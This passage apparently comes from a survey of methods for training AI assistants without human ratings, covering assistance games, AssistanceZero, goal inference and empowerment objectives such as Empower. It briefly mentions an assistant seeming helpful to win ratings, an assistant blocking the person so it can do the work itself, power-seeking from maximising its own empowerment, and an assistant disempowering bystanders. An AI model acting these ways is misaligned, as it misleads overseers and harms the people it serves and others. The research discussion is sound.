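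Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For the briefing agent, those tests should let people ignore its questions or give up, because developers can't tell when the agent has asked too many questions if a simulated user always answers.

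## Can an agent learn to assist without anyone rating its help?

Most of the methods described so far score the agent's help and make high-scoring help more likely. If the score comes from a person, or from a model that imitates one, the agent can score well by only seeming helpful. Two other approaches don't use ratings in training. In an *assistance game*, the agent works with someone whose goal it can't see, and its reward depends on that goal, not on that person's opinion of the work. *Empowerment* methods train the agent to give the person more influence over what happens next, which doesn't require knowing the person's goal.

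### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an assistance game as a game between a person and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states $s$, such as the files and the draft as they currently stand
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the person and $a^R$ for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
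- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, whose parameters $\theta$ only the person knows
- a starting distribution over states and $\theta$, which both players know
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximise the same expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$. In the briefing example, $\theta$ would describe what the person needs for her meeting, and the agent would have to infer it from what she does.

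Researchers had long tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour, usually by assuming that people act as they would if no machine were watching. In an assistance game, the person also benefits when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$.

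Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If the person were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was acting as if alone would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that recognizes the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, the person's best strategy.

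### Watching, asking and waiting

The same reasoning tells an agent when to ask a question. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the meeting is about the budget and a 40% chance that it is about the lease. As before, a draft on the wrong subject costs ten minutes and a question costs one. While the agent prepares, the person opens some files herself. The agent expects someone with a lease meeting to choose a lease file 80% of the time and a budget file 20% of the time, and the reverse for a budget meeting. If she opens a lease file, Bayes' rule gives

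$$P(\text{lease} \mid \text{lease file}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73.$$

A draft about the lease would still waste 2.7 minutes on average, so asking is better. Asking is also better if she opens a budget file, because the agent is then only 86% sure. But if it waits for a second file, it often won't need to ask:

| Files she opens | How often | Chance that the meeting is about the lease | Best move | Average cost |
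|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lease files | 28% | 91% | Write about the lease | 0.9 minutes |
| One of each | 32% | 40% | Ask | 1 minute |
| Two budget files | 40% | 4% | Write about the budget | 0.4 minutes |

If the agent waits for two files, she loses 0.72 minutes on average, compared with one minute if it asks at once. The agent should therefore wait unless she loses more than about 17 seconds to the delay itself. No one has to reward it separately for asking or waiting, because both follow from its uncertainty about a reward that it shares with her.

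Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the agent doesn't need to remember every file the person opened. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, but the calculation still grows with the number of possible goals.

### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unseen house

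*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20. In its version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. At each step, each of them can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. They share a reward equal to the reduction in the number of placements and breakages still needed to finish the house, so placing a correct block earns 1 and placing a wrong one loses 1.

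The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, using a model of human behaviour in place of the person. The assistant hardly helped, because most of its early blocks were wrong and so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

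Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A single network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- the probability of each action that the person might take next
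- a probability for each action that the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward.

The assistant then uses tree search to compare possible futures:

1. It picks an action that looks valuable or that it has rarely tried in this search.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It calculates the resulting state and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't considered yet, where the network estimates the reward still to come.
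5. It uses this result to update the value of the actions that led there, then starts again from the present.

After many rounds, the assistant favours the action that it tried most often. Since it doesn't know the goal, it estimates each reward by averaging over the possible goals:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\hat{p}$ is the network's prediction. If stone has a 70% chance of being right at some spot, placing it there earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average. If the chance is only 40%, placing it loses 0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere.

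Training alternates between having the assistant play many games with the model of the person and training the network on the records. The network learns to predict the real blueprint, the person's actions, the later reward and the moves the search favoured. The training program therefore needs the blueprints, even though the assistant never sees them while it plays.

With one model of the person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant. The researchers then used a more realistic model to compare it with assistants trained by imitation:

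| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human helper, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. They did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, arguing that people would find it hard to judge single moves, more than half of which are just steps in some direction, and that imitation often comes close to RLHF in language models. DeepMind's agents learned from people's marks on recordings of similar behaviour, so a comparison may be possible.

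Sixteen people then each built a house once for practice and four more times in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

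### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach could train language models. Messages would replace building actions, and written task descriptions would replace blueprints. One language model would play the person, and another would read the hidden description and judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. They expect an agent trained this way to ask questions when unsure and to have less reason to deceive, because misleading the simulated person wouldn't change the judge's verdict.

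This resembles CollabLLM and SWEET-RL, which also trained agents with simulated users who had hidden goals. A good judge would also be hard to build. In Minecraft, a program can count the wrong blocks, but a judge of the briefing would rely on a written description, which, like a rubric, could leave out something important. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a version for programming, in which hidden tests would define the goal.

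The agent's uncertainty is also harder to represent in language. AssistanceZero's belief is a table of ten block types at 1,100 places, but nobody can list everything a person might want from a briefing, and those wishes may change as the person reads. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed goal with a set of written goals that can grow, shrink and change. For example, someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy.

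The GOOD method prompts language models to propose sets of goals, compare them in pairs and discard unlikely ones. A set with $\alpha$ points for wins and $\beta$ for losses has an estimated strength of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The agent acts on the strongest sets and can ask about the others. Because GOOD needs no training, it shows how an existing model could keep track of goals, but not whether a model would learn to do so by playing an assistance game.

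Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version matched or beat an agent that relied on the conversation alone, at a slightly higher cost. Language models played the users and judged the results, apart from a small check with human raters. In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidate goals in pairs found the right one every time it was among them, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. The method can't choose a goal that isn't among the candidates, and when the model had to come up with them itself, the method was right only 33% of the time, no better than the alternatives.

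### Helping without a goal

An agent may be able to help without working out the goal. Someone locked in a room probably wants the key, wherever she plans to go. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind of influence, which they called empowerment:

$$\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(a_t^n; s_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

Here $a_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions from the current state $s_t$, and $s_{t+n}$ is the resulting state. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. If a person can choose among four doors to four different rooms, her empowerment is two bits. It rises to three bits if an assistant unlocks four more rooms, and falls to zero if every door leads to the same place.

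*AvE* (2020) applied the idea to a video game in which a person and an agent steer a spacecraft together. The agent tried to make the craft easier to control without inferring where the person wanted to land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) found a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated environments. In the harder versions of a task where an assistant moves obstacles, its method did much better than *AvE*'s, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. These methods use *effective* empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions the person is likely to take, not the greatest influence she could have.

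### Empower: writing the obvious part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start helpfully but keep writing past the point where the programmer has a decision to make. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to write the predictable part and then stop.

Their method, called Empower, needs only finished text. It cuts a program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely the rest is, token by token, without seeing the problem that the program solves. It then selects the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

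$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability for them and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the whole continuation must be at least about 80% likely. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 30%. The first four together are 89% likely, but all five together are 27% likely. The assistant therefore learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

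Effective empowerment here is the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the text that eventually follows. It can't exceed the token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the token is. A predictable token therefore has almost no influence in this sense, so the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it.

However, the inequality doesn't imply that every unpredictable token matters. Variable names are hard to predict, but the choice of name rarely changes what a program does. Predictable text can also matter a great deal. If most contract summaries say that the terms are standard, an assistant might fill in that sentence when the person should have stopped to think about document 31.

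### What Empower achieved

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The method can use text that people wrote, but in these experiments language models wrote the solutions, Gemma-3-27B for some assistants and Llama-3.3-70B for others. The model that wrote an assistant's training solutions also played the programmer when the researchers tested that assistant on 554 problems. The figures show how often the finished program passed all its tests:

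| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: best alternative | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.1% | 17.0% | 17.4% | 24.9% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, though one difference is small enough to be due to chance. The preprint's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning, but its tables show improvements of 31% to 191%, averaging about 107%, over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

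The simulated programmers couldn't change code once it was in the program, so any bad suggestion they accepted stayed there. This favours a cautious assistant more than real programming does. The tables also don't show how well the simulated programmers did without any assistant.

Eighteen people then tried Empower on one of two Python problems. They worked on the problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison was with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, untrained and limited to suggestions of 20 tokens:

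| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

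With 18 participants, the 95% interval for the first figure is 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and 21 of the untrained model's, so people seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more usable code. Ellis and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the assistant "completes the obvious and no more".

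The threshold in this study was much looser than in the simulations. With $\eta = 4$, a continuation qualifies if it is at least about 6% likely as a whole. A 15-token suggestion could pass if each token were about 83% likely, so the assistant sometimes guessed. The researchers chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so human preferences influenced the method even though they weren't in the training data.

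### If the model of the person is wrong

Both approaches depend on predicting what people do. In the briefing example, the agent assumed that the person would open files about the subject of her meeting. If she instead opens lease and budget files equally often, perhaps because she already knows one subject well, the agent would still treat two lease files as strong evidence that the meeting is about the lease. Its strategy of waiting for two files would then lose three minutes on average, compared with one minute for asking at once.

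An agent must also predict what the person would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the robot's belief changes depends on the person's whole strategy, not just on the action it observed. Opening the lease file is evidence of a lease meeting only if people with budget meetings open it less often.

Laidlaw and colleagues agree that an accurate model of the person is essential, and they compared eight such models. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, working alone in half the sessions and with a human helper in the other half. After ten minutes of building alone, people had completed 80% of the house, models that maximised the reward at least 99%, and a model that imitated people 41%. Adding tree search to the imitation model raised its figure to 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did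 worst overall when the researchers paired them with other models of people.

The good results with 16 new people suggest that the combined model was accurate enough for this game, but they don't show that a model could predict people as well in open conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may learn to handle only a narrow range of the conversations it will have with people.

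Empower models the person with a language model that estimates which text is predictable. If a programmer has an unusual plan, the model may wrongly predict an ordinary solution. Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems and acknowledge that other code may need a more robust estimator.

An assistance game also assumes that the person has a true reward function that the agent can identify, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects. Even predicting her behaviour perfectly wouldn't remove this assumption. Ma and colleagues use a changing set of goals, so she doesn't have to know what she wants from the start, but the agent still has to infer those goals from what she says.

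### More options, and for whom?

An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without identifying her goal, but the formula for empowerment has no term for what she wants. Unlocking eight useless rooms raises her empowerment as much as unlocking eight useful ones. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also objects that the measure ignores the limits of people's reasoning, whether they achieve their goals, and how to weigh one person's influence against another's. The person with the meeting could use forty well-indexed documents in many ways, but she asked for two pages because she had no time to read the documents.

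Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the unknown reward in an assistance game. That makes it a proxy reward, which an agent could over-optimise like any other. Empower limits this danger because it imitates selected text rather than searching for behaviour that maximises empowerment. The researchers also mention that an assistant trained to increase its *own* empowerment would seek power, but say their method avoids this risk because it aims to empower the human.

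More options for one person can also leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't find one. They measured this effect in small simulated worlds where an assistant moved boxes to empower one user while a bystander pursued a different goal. The harm to the bystander is

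$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment over the whole episode, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as acting at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the worlds.

Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander in these simulations fixed policies to isolate the assistant's effect, so neither could adapt to the assistant as a real colleague might. They found that more capable assistants did not always do more harm, and that the harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective. They suggest that a better objective could let a capable assistant help its user with less harm to others.

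### Asking people after all

Neither method trains on ratings of the assistant, but both studies relied partly on people's opinions, which can be wrong, to show that the assistant helped. The studies had 16 and 18 participants, too few to show which kinds of people benefit.

Both studies therefore also recorded what people did. In Minecraft, the blueprint fixed the goal, so a drop in building actions is good evidence that the assistant saved work. Empower's acceptance rates are weaker evidence. In its simulations, Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer and accepted suggestions of up to ten tokens from the untrained models more often than Empower's, but finished fewer correct programs with them. For the simulations, Ellis and colleagues introduced a measure that counts only correct programs and deducts for the text the programmer has to read and write. They report no such measure for the 18 people,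 even though both problems came with test cases that would have shown whether participants solved more with Empower.
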